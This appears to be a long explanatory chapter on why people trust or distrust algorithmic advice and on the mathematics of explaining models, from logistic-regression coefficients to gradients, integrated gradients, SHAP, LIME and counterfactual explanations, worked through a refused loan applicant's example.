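On average, people moved their guesses 45% of the way toward advice labelled as an algorithm's, compared with 30% for advice labelled as coming from people, a difference of 0.42 standard deviations. Someone who first guessed 143 pounds and was advised 163 would move 45% of the way by changing their guess to 152. The results were similar for predictions of song rankings and romantic attraction. The 199 researchers whom the team asked to predict the attraction result expected people to prefer human advice.

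This preference weakened when people had to choose between the algorithm's estimate and their own. Professional forecasters also relied less on algorithmic advice than lay people did, and their accuracy suffered. The tasks were low-stakes, and none involved a decision about the participant. Still, the experiments show that people can readily follow an algorithm when they know nothing about it except that it is an algorithm.

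### Mistakes, individual cases and control

Something else, then, must sometimes turn people against algorithms, perhaps seeing them fail. In *Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) ran five studies in which people could bet on a statistical model's forecasts or a human's. In the first, 361 participants used application data to predict how well business students had done. Before betting, some saw the results of 15 forecasts by the model, by themselves or by both, and others saw none.

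People who had seen the model's forecasts were less likely to bet on it than people who had not, even though the model was more accurate than they were. This was true even of those who had watched it outperform the human. Average confidence in the model, on a five-point scale, was 3.04 among people who had seen no forecasts and 2.49 among those who had seen only the model's. Seeing their own errors did not significantly reduce people's confidence in themselves. The pattern was the same in two later studies, on airline passenger numbers, in which the humans' errors were nearly twice as large as the model's.

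Opacity can't explain the difference between these groups, because they all had the same brief description of the model. As Logg and colleagues point out, participants who had not seen the model make mistakes chose it more often than they chose the human.

More recent work raises doubts about whether people judge machines more harshly than they judge other people. In four experiments, Müller-Trede, Sajons and Shvartsman, in *People Avoid Algorithms (and Other People) After Seeing Them Make Blatant Mistakes*, found that the obviousness of a mistake matters most. People avoided algorithms more after an obvious mistake than after one that was just as wrong but harder to spot, and they reacted in much the same way to a person who made an obvious mistake. Reich, Kaju and Maglio (2022) found in seven preregistered studies that people often wrongly assume algorithms cannot learn from their mistakes.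 This suggests that telling people an algorithm can learn may reduce their distrust, although it does not explain any of the algorithm's decisions.

Distrust may also come from doubt that an algorithm can handle an individual case. *AI aversion or appreciation?* (2025), a meta-analysis, combines 442 results from 163 studies with 82,078 participants. According to MIT Sloan, coders rated each setting on whether people would see AI as more capable than humans and whether the task needed personal treatment. People preferred AI by 0.27 standard deviations where it seemed more capable and personal treatment was unnecessary, and preferred humans by 0.50 everywhere else. The refused loan applicant with a past hospital stay would belong in the second group. Opacity was not one of the two dimensions, so we cannot tell from the analysis how much it adds to distrust, but those two dimensions alone account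 for much of the disagreement between studies.

The average preference for humans may also be fading. *Not all AI is created equal* (2025), which analyses 440 results from 76,142 people over two decades, puts it at 0.21 standard deviations overall and close to zero in the most recent years. It was also smaller in more realistic studies. Antoniou (2025), in *Understanding the Source of Algorithmic Aversion*, found no aversion at all when people evaluated answers to economic questions. AI models have generally become harder to read over those two decades, so opacity is unlikely to drive the average by itself. (The polls show worry about AI rising, but they ask about its effects on society, which is a different matter from taking its advice on a task.)

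Loss of control is the only rival explanation for distrust that researchers have tested directly against opacity. The studies in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2016) suggested that people will use an imperfect algorithm if they can modify its forecasts even slightly. Bohlen, Kruschel and colleagues (2025) tested this idea again in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion with Transparency*, a preregistered study in which 280 people predicted hourly bike rentals for money. About half saw graphs of exactly how an interpretable model used each feature, such as temperature or time of day, and the rest were not shown how it worked. Separately, the researchers varied whether people could adjust the model's predictions.

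Of the 180 participants who had to choose whether to use the model, 73.9% did so if they could adjust each prediction by up to 50 bikes, compared with 51.1% if they could not. Participants chose the model only slightly more often when they had seen graphs of how it worked (63.9%) than when they had not (60.2%), a difference that could easily be due to chance. The sample was too small to rule out a moderate benefit, and people saw the graphs only once, before they knew they would have a choice. They also had little reason to find bike rentals mysterious. Still, the graphs faithfully explained a readable model, and they increased its use far less than a small amount of control did.

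### How much of the unease an explanation could remove

The best available estimate comes from another experiment in the *Supplemental Materials for The Human Black-Box*. About 200 people imagined that a recruiter or an algorithm had rejected them for a job after reviewing their video interview. On a seven-point scale, their trust in the decision averaged 4.05 for the recruiter and 2.88 for the algorithm. Statistical analysis linked 0.44 points of that gap (about 37%) to people's weaker sense of understanding the algorithm. The other 0.74 points remained after accounting for understanding.

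The 37% figure is rough. Respondents rated both their understanding and their trust, and someone who dislikes algorithms might give low ratings for both, which would inflate the link between them. But results from a third group support a figure of around that size. People in this group wrote about how they differed from a recruiter before rating one, which lowered their sense of understanding by about a point and their trust by 0.42 points.

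A short explanation closed about half the gap in willingness in one medical experiment and nearly all of it in the other, which suggests a larger share. The bike rental study suggests a smaller one. Across 32 experiments on remedies of every kind, *Interaction Context is Key* (2025) reports an average effect of only 0.23. Given these results, a third to a half seems a reasonable guess for people who are new to a system and feel that they don't understand it. The share is probably lower for people who have already seen the system make an obvious mistake.

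Even that share covers only the extra distrust that people feel towards an algorithm compared with a human. People trusted the recruiter only moderately too, and explaining the algorithm would not address whatever made them wary of both. The Michael Dukakis Institute's *For Patients to Trust Medical AI, They Need to Understand It* mentions other beliefs that may contribute to the rest of the gap, namely that medical AI overlooks patients' unique needs, performs worse than a human provider and can't be held accountable in the same way. An explanation might correct the belief about performance if it is false. To address the other two, a patient or a loan applicant would need someone who can consider her circumstances and answer for the decision.

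## The mathematics of linear models: what their coefficients explain

The loan formula that an officer can check with a calculator is a linear model, meaning a weighted sum of features. In linear regression, the simplest kind, the total is itself the prediction, such as a wage or a house price:

prediction = intercept + (coefficient 1 × feature 1) + (coefficient 2 × feature 2) + …

The intercept is a constant equal to the prediction for a case whose features are all zero. To fit the model, a computer finds the intercept and coefficients that minimize the sum of the squared differences between predictions and recorded outcomes.

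A lender wants the probability that someone will repay, which must lie between 0 and 1, whereas a weighted sum can come to any number. Logistic regression solves this by using the sum to predict log-odds. The odds of an event are the probability that it happens divided by the probability that it doesn't, so a probability of 80% means odds of 4. The log-odds are the natural logarithm of the odds. They are 0 at a probability of 50%, positive above it and negative below it, and they have no upper or lower limit. To turn them back into a probability:

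probability = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−log-odds))

Suppose the bank has fitted this model to its past loans:

log-odds of repayment = 1.0 + 0.03 × income − 4 × debt share − 0.8 × missed payments

Income is in thousands of dollars a year, and debt share is the fraction of income spent on repaying debts. The woman the bank refused earns $30,000 a year, has a debt share of 0.5 and has missed two payments. Her score is 1.0 + 0.9 − 2.0 − 1.6 = −1.7, which corresponds to a probability of about 15%.

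### What the coefficients give exactly

A linear model's formula is its complete decision rule, so an auditor who has it can recalculate every decision the bank made last year and score hypothetical applicants. An auditor can't do this with a post-hoc summary of a deep network.

The formula also gives the exact effect of any change. With one missed payment instead of two, the applicant would score −0.9, or about a 29% chance of repayment. Suppose the bank lends to anyone who scores 0 or more, a 50% chance (a real lender would demand far better odds). Even with no missed payments, she would score −0.1 and the bank would still refuse her. She would also have to cut her debt share from 0.5 to 0.475. If only her income changed, she would need almost 87,000 dollars. Statements about what would have had to be different are called counterfactual explanations, and for a linear model they take only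 a line of algebra.

A regulator can check the formula for features that should not be there. The formula has no term for sex or postcode, so two applicants who differ only in those respects must get the same score. These features can still affect scores indirectly. If the women in the bank's records earn less than the men, the income term will lower women's scores on average.

Finally, the coefficients show how much each feature contributed to a score, provided that someone first chooses a baseline to compare the applicant with. The usual choice is the average applicant. Suppose she earns 40,000 dollars, has a debt share of 0.3 and has missed 0.5 payments, which gives her a score of 0.6. Each feature's contribution is then

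contribution = coefficient × (applicant's value − average value)

Income contributes 0.03 × (30 − 40) = −0.3. Debt share contributes −4 × (0.5 − 0.3) = −0.8, and missed payments contribute −0.8 × (2 − 0.5) = −1.2. These add up to −2.3, the gap between 0.6 and −1.7. The usual form of SHAP, a popular feature attribution method for complex models, reduces to this sum when applied to a linear model. Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues (2023) derive this result in *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables* for two features whose averages are zero, so each contribution is the coefficient times the value.

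The choice of baseline matters more than it might seem. The table breaks down the same score in three ways.

| Compared with | Baseline score | Income | Debt share | Missed payments | Her score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The average applicant | 0.6 | −0.3 | −0.8 | −1.2 | −1.7 |
| Someone with zero for every feature | 1.0 | +0.9 | −2.0 | −1.6 | −1.7 |
| Someone who earns 100,000 dollars, with no debts or missed payments | 4.0 | −2.1 | −2.0 | −1.6 | −1.7 |

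The main reason for the refusal is missed payments in the first row, debt in the second and income in the third. All three are faithful to the model. A bank that has to name its main reason therefore has some freedom to pick one, even with a formula anyone can read.

A baseline of zero is often the least helpful. In a model of daily bicycle rentals, Pressbooks' *Explain Individual Predictions* multiplies coefficients by raw values. This attributes 177.6 extra rentals to a temperature of 1.6 degrees Celsius on a January day, although the cold presumably kept riders at home. The chapter deals with this by plotting each day's effects against their spread over all days.

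### Odds ratios

In logistic regression, a coefficient adds to the log-odds, which few people understand intuitively. Analysts therefore often raise e to the power of the coefficient to get an odds ratio, the number by which the odds multiply when the feature goes up by one. The coefficient of −0.8 for missed payments gives an odds ratio of e^(−0.8), or about 0.45, so each extra missed payment cuts the odds of repayment by 55%. One fewer missed payment multiplies the odds by 2.2. In a model of cervical cancer risk that the statistician Christoph Molnar uses as an example, the coefficient for the number of past sexually transmitted infections is 0.82, which gives an odds ratio of 2.27.

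The same odds ratio changes people's probabilities by different amounts, depending on where they start. One fewer missed payment raises the refused applicant's probability from 15% to 29%, a gain of 14 percentage points, but someone already at 90% would gain only about five. *Are Logistic Models Really Interpretable?* (Dervovic, Lécué and colleagues, 2024) illustrates how this difference can decide an outcome, using two people who learn that a one-unit increase in some feature multiplies their odds of a bad outcome by five. Alice's risk rises from 10% to 36%, while Bob's rises from 25% to 62.5%, which puts him over the 50% threshold for high risk. Neither could have seen this from the coefficient without converting it to a change in probability, and most of the 36 AI practitioners tested in the study could not work out the size of such changes.

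Their remedy is to replace the curve between log-odds and probability with the best-fitting straight line:

approximate probability = 0.5 + log-odds ÷ 5.2

Under this approximation, each missed payment lowers every applicant's estimated chance of repaying by about 15 percentage points. The refused woman's estimate is 17% instead of 15%, and with one fewer missed payment it would be 33% instead of 29%. However, the approximation rounds estimates below about 7% to zero and those above about 93% to 100%, so it would not suit a lender whose customers nearly all repay.

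### Comparing coefficients

The coefficient for debt share (−4) is 133 times as large in size as the one for income (0.03), but this doesn't make debt 133 times as important. Debt share stays between 0 and 1 for someone who lives within her income, while income varies by tens of thousands of dollars. If the bank recorded income in dollars instead of thousands of dollars, the income coefficient would shrink to 0.00003 and every prediction would stay the same.

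The usual fix is to standardise, which means multiplying each coefficient by its feature's standard deviation, a measure of how much the feature varies. If the standard deviations are 20 for income, 0.15 for debt share and 1 for missed payments, the standardised coefficients are 0.6, −0.6 and −0.8, and the three features look about equally important. Standardised coefficients depend on the applicants as well as the formula. In a town where everyone earns about the same, the standardised coefficient for income would be close to zero, though a pay rise would help each applicant as much as before.

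scikit-learn's *Common pitfalls in the interpretation of coefficients of linear models*, a tutorial for a widely used machine learning library, shows the effect on real data. It predicts the hourly wages of 534 Americans in 1985. Going by the raw coefficients, union membership matters most, at 0.117 in size, against 0.035 for a year of work experience. But people differ by decades in experience, and after scaling, experience counts for roughly ten times as much as union membership.

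Even experts can easily get units wrong. The tutorial's model predicts the base-10 logarithm of the hourly wage, so a coefficient of 0.055 for education means that each extra year raises the predicted wage by about 13%, or around a dollar for someone earning eight dollars an hour. The tutorial incorrectly states that the increase is 0.055 dollars an hour.

### Features that overlap

Suppose the bank enters missed payments twice, once from its own records and once from a credit bureau, and the two figures always agree. The computer must then divide a weight of −0.8 between two identical columns. It could give −0.8 to the first and 0 to the second, or −0.4 to each, or +5 to the first and −5.8 to the second. All three splits give every applicant the same score. But someone reading the coefficients would conclude from the first split that the bureau's record doesn't matter, and from the last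 that missing payments with the bank improves an applicant's chances.

Exact copies are rare, but statisticians often encounter near copies, a problem they call multicollinearity. In the wage data, experience equals age minus years of education minus six for almost everyone. The tutorial's model gives a year of education a coefficient of 0.055, a year of experience 0.035 and a year of age −0.031. Dropping age and changing the coefficients for education and experience to 0.024 and 0.004 would give almost the same predictions, but would cut the apparent value of a year of education by more than half.

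Each coefficient is supposed to measure the effect of one feature while all the others stay the same. In this model that is nearly impossible, since nobody can gain a year of schooling while her age and experience both stay fixed. When scikit-learn refitted the model on different parts of the data, the coefficients for age and experience kept switching signs, with one negative whenever the other was positive.

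A standard formula gives the size of the problem. If the features are standardised,

variance of a coefficient = (variance of the unexplained part of the outcome ÷ number of cases) × 1 ÷ (1 − R²)

where R² is the share of the feature's variation that the other features can predict. If they predict 99% of it, the last factor is 100, and the coefficient's margin of error is ten times what it would be if the feature were unrelated to the others. The bank would need 100 times as many loans to make up for this.

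More data doesn't always make coefficients easier to interpret, though. In *The limits of interpretability in multiple linear regression*, Sharma, Liu and colleagues (2026) predicted the temperature below which a material becomes superconducting from 81 features. Two of these, the mean and the geometric mean of the material's atomic masses, carry almost the same information, and each by itself is related to the temperature in the same direction, but the model gave them coefficients with opposite signs. Raising the sample from 810 to 16,200 made the coefficients much more stable but barely changed their average values, which still had opposite signs. The model wasn't overfitted either, since it did about as well on new materials as on those it was trained on.

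Analysts can adjust such coefficients in several ways, each of which gives a different account of the same data. Ridge regression, which penalises large coefficients, shares the weight between overlapping features. In the wage model, it made the coefficients for age and experience both positive. The lasso, which sets some coefficients to exactly zero, keeps one of the pair and drops the other, but which one can depend on the sample. Sharma and colleagues find that ridge works better than ordinary regression, but warn that its coefficients can change drastically with the strength of the penalty while the predictions hardly change.

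A simple way to explain a refusal to an applicant when features overlap is to report those features as a group. The two records of missed payments together contribute −1.2 to her score, no matter how the model splits the weight between them.

### A feature that only removes noise

Even a stable and unique coefficient can mislead. Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues (2013) give an example from brain research in *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging*. One sensor picks up a brain signal mixed with the heartbeat, and a second sensor picks up only the heartbeat:

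x1 = signal + heartbeat

x2 = heartbeat

The best way to recover the signal is to calculate x1 − x2, so the ideal model has coefficients of 1 and −1. These are equal in size, although the second sensor, x2, contains no information about the signal. Statisticians call a feature like x2 a suppressor. In another example, the suppressor gets twice the weight of the informative feature. The informative feature alone has a correlation of 0.83 with the right answer, the suppressor alone has 0.04, and the two together reach 0.92. A surgeon who used large weights to locate a brain function could cut in the wrong place.

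Suppressors can occur in lending too. Suppose default depends on the card debt carried over from month to month, but the bank knows only the total balance and this month's purchases. Purchases by themselves are unrelated to default, but the best model subtracts them from the balance, so their coefficient lowers the predicted risk. An applicant who read the formula and bought more to lower her predicted risk would not change it, because her balance would rise by the same amount.

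Haufe and colleagues propose correcting for this by calculating how each feature varies with the model's output. In the brain example, the output is the pure signal. The heartbeat doesn't vary with it, so x2 gets zero. Wilming and colleagues confirm that this works in a more general two-feature model, where SHAP and several other popular methods still give the suppressor credit. But the corrected value measures something different from the coefficient, and removing the second sensor because of its zero would make the model worse. Another idea is to remove the correlations between features before training. Clark, Karastoyanov and colleagues (2026), in *The effect of whitening on explanation performance*, tried five ways of doing so with 16 attribution methods and found that the benefit varied a great deal between methods and models.

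How much this matters depends on what the explanation is for. Wilming and colleagues count a feature as important only if it is statistically related to the outcome, and by that standard a suppressor's coefficient is wrong, but it still accurately describes what the model calculates. A loan applicant who wants to check the bank's calculation needs the coefficient, and suppressors harm her only if she takes it as advice.

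A regulator can't tell whether a linear model discriminates just by checking whether a forbidden feature, such as sex, has a coefficient of zero. Haufe, Wilming and colleagues (2024) point out in *Explainable AI needs formalization* that a hiring model may use a coefficient for sex to cancel out a difference that has nothing to do with job performance. For example, if women score lower on a test than men who would do the job equally well, a model that adds points for women is correcting for the test, and removing the coefficient would bring the unfairness back.

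### From the model to the world

The applicant might take the coefficient of −0.8 to mean that missed payments cause people to default. More likely, losing a job or falling ill causes both. If the bank agreed to delete one missed payment from her file, the model's estimate would rise from 15% to 29%, but she would be no more able to repay. The pneumonia model's low risk rating for patients with asthma also reflected a correlation rather than a cause, so the model would have been a dangerous guide to treatment.

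In scikit-learn's wage model example, a government wants to know whether paying for more education would raise wages. Able people may both stay in school longer and earn more at any level of schooling. The model has no measure of ability, so the coefficient for education includes some of the effect of ability and overstates how much schooling raises wages. Surveying more people would not fix this, but an experiment, a measure of ability, or some other knowledge of what causes what might.

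Coefficients are also estimates. Molnar's cancer model gives smoking a coefficient of 0.26 (an odds ratio of 1.30) with a standard error of 0.37. Within two standard errors, the data are consistent with anything from a fairly protective effect to more than doubled odds. This uncertainty doesn't matter when checking how the model scored a patient, because the model uses only the 0.26 estimate for smoking, but it means the coefficient provides almost no evidence about whether smoking raises the risk of cervical cancer.

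The real relationship may not be a straight line. Kunievsky (2025), in *Linear Regression in a Nonlinear World*, shows that a coefficient can still be a weighted average of the true slopes, as long as the feature is linearly related to the other features. Otherwise, the coefficient is biased even as an average. Suppose an extra 10,000 dollars matters a lot to someone who earns 20,000 and hardly at all to someone who earns 200,000. The bank's model would apply the same coefficient of 0.03 to both, which would be too low for the first person and too high for the second.

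### Where readability runs out

Extra features make a linear model harder to read well before it has the thousands of features Lipton had in mind. In experiments reported in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Goldstein and colleagues, 2021), people predicted the output of a two-feature model better than that of an eight-feature one.

Interactions make a linear model harder to read much faster than extra features do. Suppose that missed payments are a worse sign in people who are deep in debt. The bank can allow for this with another term, −1 × debt share × missed payments. A missed payment now lowers the score by 0.8 plus the applicant's debt share, which is 1.3 for the refused woman and 0.8 for someone without debts, so no single odds ratio applies to everyone. Each feature's contribution is also less clear, because the new term belongs to debt and missed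 payments jointly, and any division of it between them is a convention. Ten features have 45 possible pairs, 100 have 4,950 and 1,000 have nearly half a million, not counting interactions among three or more.

Without such terms, however, a linear model cannot represent interactions or curved relationships. Three types of model can represent some of these patterns and remain interpretable.

A score card gives whole-number points that people can add up in their heads. If the bank multiplies its log-odds by ten, everyone starts with 10 points, gains 3 for every 10,000 dollars of income, loses 4 for every tenth of debt share and loses 8 for each missed payment. The refused applicant gets 10 + 9 − 20 − 16 = −17. Score cards can also divide a feature into bands. A card that gives 9 points for incomes from 20,000 to 40,000 dollars, 15 up to 60,000 and 17 above that can reflect that extra income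 matters less at higher incomes. The drawback is that a one-dollar raise across the 40,000-dollar boundary adds 6 points.

A small decision tree replaces the sum with a series of questions. The first might be whether the applicant has missed two or more payments. If she has, the next might be whether her debt share is above 0.4. If it is, the bank refuses her, and those two answers are the full explanation. Trees handle interactions naturally, since debt can matter on one branch and not on another. But they treat everyone at the end of a branch alike, and the maximum number of outcomes doubles with each level of questions, from eight at three levels to 1,024 at ten. A slightly different set of past loans can also produce a tree with a different first question.

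A generalized additive model (GAM) keeps the sum but replaces each coefficient with a curve:

log-odds = intercept + f1(income) + f2(debt share) + f3(missed payments)

The computer learns the shape of each curve from the data. Because the model only adds the curves together, the bank can plot each one on its own graph and read an applicant's contributions from the plots. For this reason, *A Step Towards Inherently Interpretable Causal Machine Learning Models For Decision Support* (2026) counts GAMs as readable even when the individual curves are complicated. Suppose the curve for missed payments is 0 for none, −1.2 for one and −1.6 for two. The refused applicant's score is still −1.7. But removing one missed payment would now raise her chance only to about 21%, instead of 29%, because most of the penalty comes from the first missed payment, which a single coefficient could not show.

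Readers can misread the curves of a GAM in the same ways as coefficients. When features overlap, part of one feature's curve can shift to another's, and *Explainable AI needs formalization* notes that suppressors mislead readers of GAMs in much the same way as readers of linear models.

Some developers add a neural network to a linear formula to capture what the formula misses. *findr* (2026), a credit-scoring method of this kind, produces coefficients that look just like those of logistic regression. On loan data where the relationships were roughly linear, the coefficients came close to explaining the decisions. They did not on two other sets of credit data, because the decisions also depended on the network. A lender using such a method could give a refused applicant a short, readable list of coefficients that leaves out part of the reason for the refusal.

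## The mathematics of deep networks: how their outputs are explained

Each unit in a deep network computes a weighted sum of its inputs, much as a linear model does, and then applies a simple rule to the total. The most common rule, known as ReLU, replaces any negative total with zero. Suppose the bank's network had just one unit, which works out a penalty from two features, missed payments (a) and debt (b), each on a scale from 0 to 1:

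penalty = max(0, 2a + b − 2)

The refused applicant scores 1 on both, so her penalty is 1. Someone who scores 0 on both has a total of −2, so their penalty is 0. The calculation is simple, but the main explanation methods attribute different amounts of her penalty to debt.

### Why a network has no coefficients

The bank's linear formula subtracted 0.8 points for each missed payment, for every applicant. In the penalty unit, the effect of debt depends on missed payments, even though the weight on debt is always 1. For someone with a = 0, raising debt from 0 to 1 moves the total from −2 to −1, so the penalty stays at 0. For someone with a = 1, the same increase raises the penalty from 0 to 1.

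A single unit is still easy to describe, because it is either off or follows the formula 2a + b − 2. In a network of such units, each combination of on and off units has its own linear formula. Ten units allow up to 1,024 combinations and a hundred allow up to about 10^30, although real inputs reach only some of them. So a network has coefficients of a sort, but they can change from one applicant to the next, and the full list is too long for anyone to read.

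A single stored weight is even less informative on its own. If an engineer multiplies everything inside the penalty unit by ten and divides the result by ten, the formula becomes max(0, 20a + 10b − 20) ÷ 10. The weight on missed payments rises from 2 to 20, but every applicant gets the same penalty. The weight's sign is no more informative, because a later layer may multiply the penalty by a negative number, and a layer after that may reverse the effect again.

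Often the inputs are not reasons either. A loan applicant knows what her income is, but a colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels reaches an image network as 150,528 brightness values. Even if a doctor knew exactly how one pixel's green value affected the output, she would not know why the network rated a mole as cancerous, because that pixel would show a different bit of skin if the patient moved slightly.

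Most explanation methods therefore leave the whole network aside and deal with one output at a time.

### Gradients

A gradient, the rate at which the output changes when one input changes slightly and the others stay fixed, is the closest thing a network has to a coefficient. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, call gradients a "natural analog" of coefficients. Gradients also take little computation, because the software that trains networks already computes them.

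At the refused applicant's values, the penalty unit is on, so the gradients are 2 for missed payments and 1 for debt. They add up to 3, although her penalty is 1. Gradients describe the effect of small changes, and the one for missed payments holds only until that score falls from 1 to 0.5. The penalty is then 0, and a further fall makes no difference.

A gradient can also miss a feature that matters. Sundararajan and colleagues give the example of a network that computes 1 − max(0, 1 − x). If x is the number of missed payments, the output rises from 0 to 1 with the first missed payment and then stays at 1. For someone who has missed two, the gradient is zero, even though only missed payments could have raised the output.

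### Integrated gradients

Sundararajan and colleagues deal with this by choosing a baseline, such as an applicant with no problems or a completely black image, and moving in a straight line from the baseline to the actual case. Their method, integrated gradients, averages each feature's gradient along the way and multiplies it by the distance that the feature has moved:

share of feature i = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + t(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dt

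Here F is the network, x is the case, x′ is the baseline and t runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the case.

With a baseline of 0 for both features, the applicant's two scores rise together, and at point t the total inside the unit is 3t − 2. This is negative until t reaches 2/3, so both gradients are 0 for the first two thirds of the line. For the last third, the gradient is 2 for missed payments and 1 for debt. The averages over the whole line are 2/3 and 1/3, which add up to her penalty of 1. Sundararajan and colleagues prove that the shares always add up to the difference between the output and the baseline output, a property they call completeness. In practice, a computer approximates the integral with 20 to 300 gradient calculations.

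The baseline matters here just as it did for linear models. If the baseline is a black image, a black pixel in the input matches it and so gets no credit, however much the network depends on that pixel. That could be a problem for a doctor who wants to know whether the darkness of a mole affected the result.

Sundararajan and colleagues also argued that, among methods that follow a single path from baseline to case, theirs is the only one that always gives equal credit to interchangeable inputs. Other researchers later found counterexamples to the paper's uniqueness claims. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (Lundstrom and Razaviyayn, 2023) gives four sets of conditions, each of which uniquely identifies the method within a class of attribution methods.

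### Shapley values

In cooperative game theory, Shapley values divide a payoff among players who earned it together. SHAP treats the features as the players and the model's output as the payoff. It adds the features one at a time, records how much the output changes when each one joins, and averages over every possible order. If v(S) is the output when only the features in group S have joined, and there are M features in all, then

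share of feature i = sum over all groups S without i of [|S|! × (M − |S| − 1)! ÷ M!] × [v(S with i) − v(S)]

where |S| is the number of features in the group and, for example, 3! means 3 × 2 × 1. The first bracket is the fraction of orders in which exactly the features in S come before feature i.

The penalty unit has two features, which can join in two orders. If missed payments join first, the total is 2 − 2 = 0 and the penalty stays at 0. Debt then joins and adds the penalty of 1. If debt joins first, the total is 1 − 2 = −1, the penalty stays at 0, and missed payments then add the 1. Each feature adds 1 in one order and 0 in the other, so each gets the average, 1/2. The larger weight on missed payments does not give them a larger share, because neither feature can trigger the penalty alone.

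Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, introduced SHAP and showed that these values are the only ones of their type with three properties:

- The shares add up to the output, counting from a base value.
- A feature that is absent gets no share.
- If a model changes so that a feature contributes at least as much as before, whatever the other inputs, its share does not fall.

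The result holds only after someone has decided what "absent" means, so it is weaker than it may sound. In the example, absent features took the value 0. SHAP instead defines v(S) as the model's average output over cases that match this one on the features in S.

With that definition, it is possible to prove that SHAP agrees with the coefficients of a linear model when the features are independent. Take a model with intercept c and weights w₁, w₂ and so on, and write mⱼ for the average value of feature j. If the features are independent, knowing some of them doesn't change what we expect of the others. So the model's average output, given the features in S, uses the applicant's own values for S and the averages for the rest:

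v(S) = c + (sum of wⱼxⱼ for the features in S) + (sum of wⱼmⱼ for the other features)

When feature i joins, only its own term changes, from wᵢmᵢ to wᵢxᵢ. Therefore

v(S with i) − v(S) = wᵢ(xᵢ − mᵢ)

This difference is the same for every group S, and the fractions in the Shapley formula add up to 1, so the weighted average is also wᵢ(xᵢ − mᵢ), the coefficient times the applicant's distance from the average. For the woman the bank refused, SHAP would therefore return the same contributions as the bank's coefficients give, starting from the average applicant's score. (Lundberg and Lee state the result with the intercept as the starting value, but then the contributions don't generally add up to the output.) The proof applies to her log-odds score but not to her 15% probability of repaying, because the probability is not a weighted sum.

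If the features are not independent, SHAP can give credit to a feature that the model ignores. Suppose the applicant's file includes the average income in her neighbourhood, which has a coefficient of zero in the model. Someone who learns that she lives in a poor area will expect her own income, and therefore her score, to be lower. The neighbourhood figure therefore changes v(S) and receives a share of the credit. Analysts can avoid this by assuming independence, as many SHAP calculations do, but the calculation then averages over combinations of features that no real applicant has.

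Exact calculation quickly becomes impossible as the number of features grows. Twenty features form about a million groups, and a hundred form about 10^30, so programs use a sample of the groups or shortcuts that suit a particular type of model. Sundararajan and colleagues add that, for an image, the half-complete cases may look unlike anything in the network's training data, so its outputs for them may be a poor guide to how it handles normal images.

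### A local stand-in: LIME

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, proposed a method that needs nothing except the ability to run the model. LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations) fits a small linear formula that imitates the model near one case. It works as follows:

1. Divide the case into parts that a person can recognise, such as the words of a text or patches of similar pixels in an image.
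2. Make thousands of copies of the case with random parts switched off, for example by deleting words or greying out patches.
3. Run the model on every copy and record the output.
4. Give each copy a weight that shrinks with its distance from the original, e^(−distance² ÷ width²), where the user sets the width.
5. Choose a few parts, perhaps ten, and find the linear formula on those parts that minimises the sum of weight × (model output − formula output)².

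The coefficients of that formula are the explanation. In 2016, it took about ten minutes to explain one output of an image network, and under three seconds on a laptop to explain one output of a forest of 1,000 decision trees.

Ribeiro and colleagues tried LIME on a program that sorted online posts by whether they were about Christianity or atheism. The program was right 94% of the time on posts it had not seen. But for one post, LIME picked out "Posting", "Host" and "Re", words from the message header that are unrelated to religion. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were about atheism. The program had learned a quirk of the data that could not be seen from its accuracy score.

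LIME's answers depend on settings that have no obviously correct value. For the penalty unit there are only four copies, with outputs of 0, 0, 0 and 1. If all four count equally, the best formula is −1/4 + a/2 + b/2. If a copy's weight halves with each feature switched off, it is −4/9 + 2a/3 + 2b/3. The applicant's penalty is 1, but the first formula gives 3/4 and the second gives 8/9. Lundberg and Lee proved that a particular choice of weights makes this kind of regression calculate Shapley values, which here are 1/2 for each feature, with an intercept of zero.

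Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge two further limits. A network's output may curve too sharply, even close to the case being explained, for any straight-line formula to fit. The parts being altered may also not match the features the model uses. For example, if a model labels photographs "retro" because of their sepia tint, greying out patches will never reveal that. LIME users can at least measure how well the formula fits the altered copies and report the result with the explanation.

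### Counterfactual explanations

A refused loan applicant may care less about how much each input contributed to her score than about what would have got her the loan. A counterfactual explanation gives the case closest to hers that the model would have approved. For a neural network, a program has to search for that case, typically by adjusting the inputs step by step and checking the output each time. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017) argued for this approach in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, as a way to help people understand a decision, contest it, or get a different result in future.

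The applicant's penalty would disappear if her missed-payments score fell from 1 to 0.5, if her debt score fell from 1 to 0, or if the two fell together to 0.6 and 0.8. Which of these is closest to her current scores depends on how the bank measures distance. If it adds up the changes, the first is closest, with a total of 0.5. If it uses straight-line distance, the third is closest, at about 0.45. The bank should also rule out changes that nobody can make, such as becoming younger, and it may prefer changes that are easy for this applicant.

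Anyone who can run the model can check a counterfactual. If a bank tells a loan applicant that a debt score of 0 would have removed the penalty, she or a regulator can test this by submitting the altered application. But a counterfactual describes only one other input, and it doesn't show whether the model treats people in her position fairly. Counterfactuals are often useless for images, because the smallest change that alters a network's answer may be scattered pixel adjustments that nobody can see.

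### Five answers about one penalty

| Method | Question it answers | Missed payments | Debt |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gradients | How fast does the penalty change if one feature changes slightly? | 2 | 1 |
| Integrated gradients | How much does each feature add as both rise together from the baseline? | 2/3 | 1/3 |
| Shapley values | How much does each feature add on average if they join one at a time? | 1/2 | 1/2 |
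| LIME (weight halves per feature switched off) | Which weighted sum best imitates the penalty when features switch on and off? | 2/3 | 2/3 |
| Counterfactual | How far must one feature fall, with the other unchanged, to remove the penalty? | To 0.5 | To 0 |

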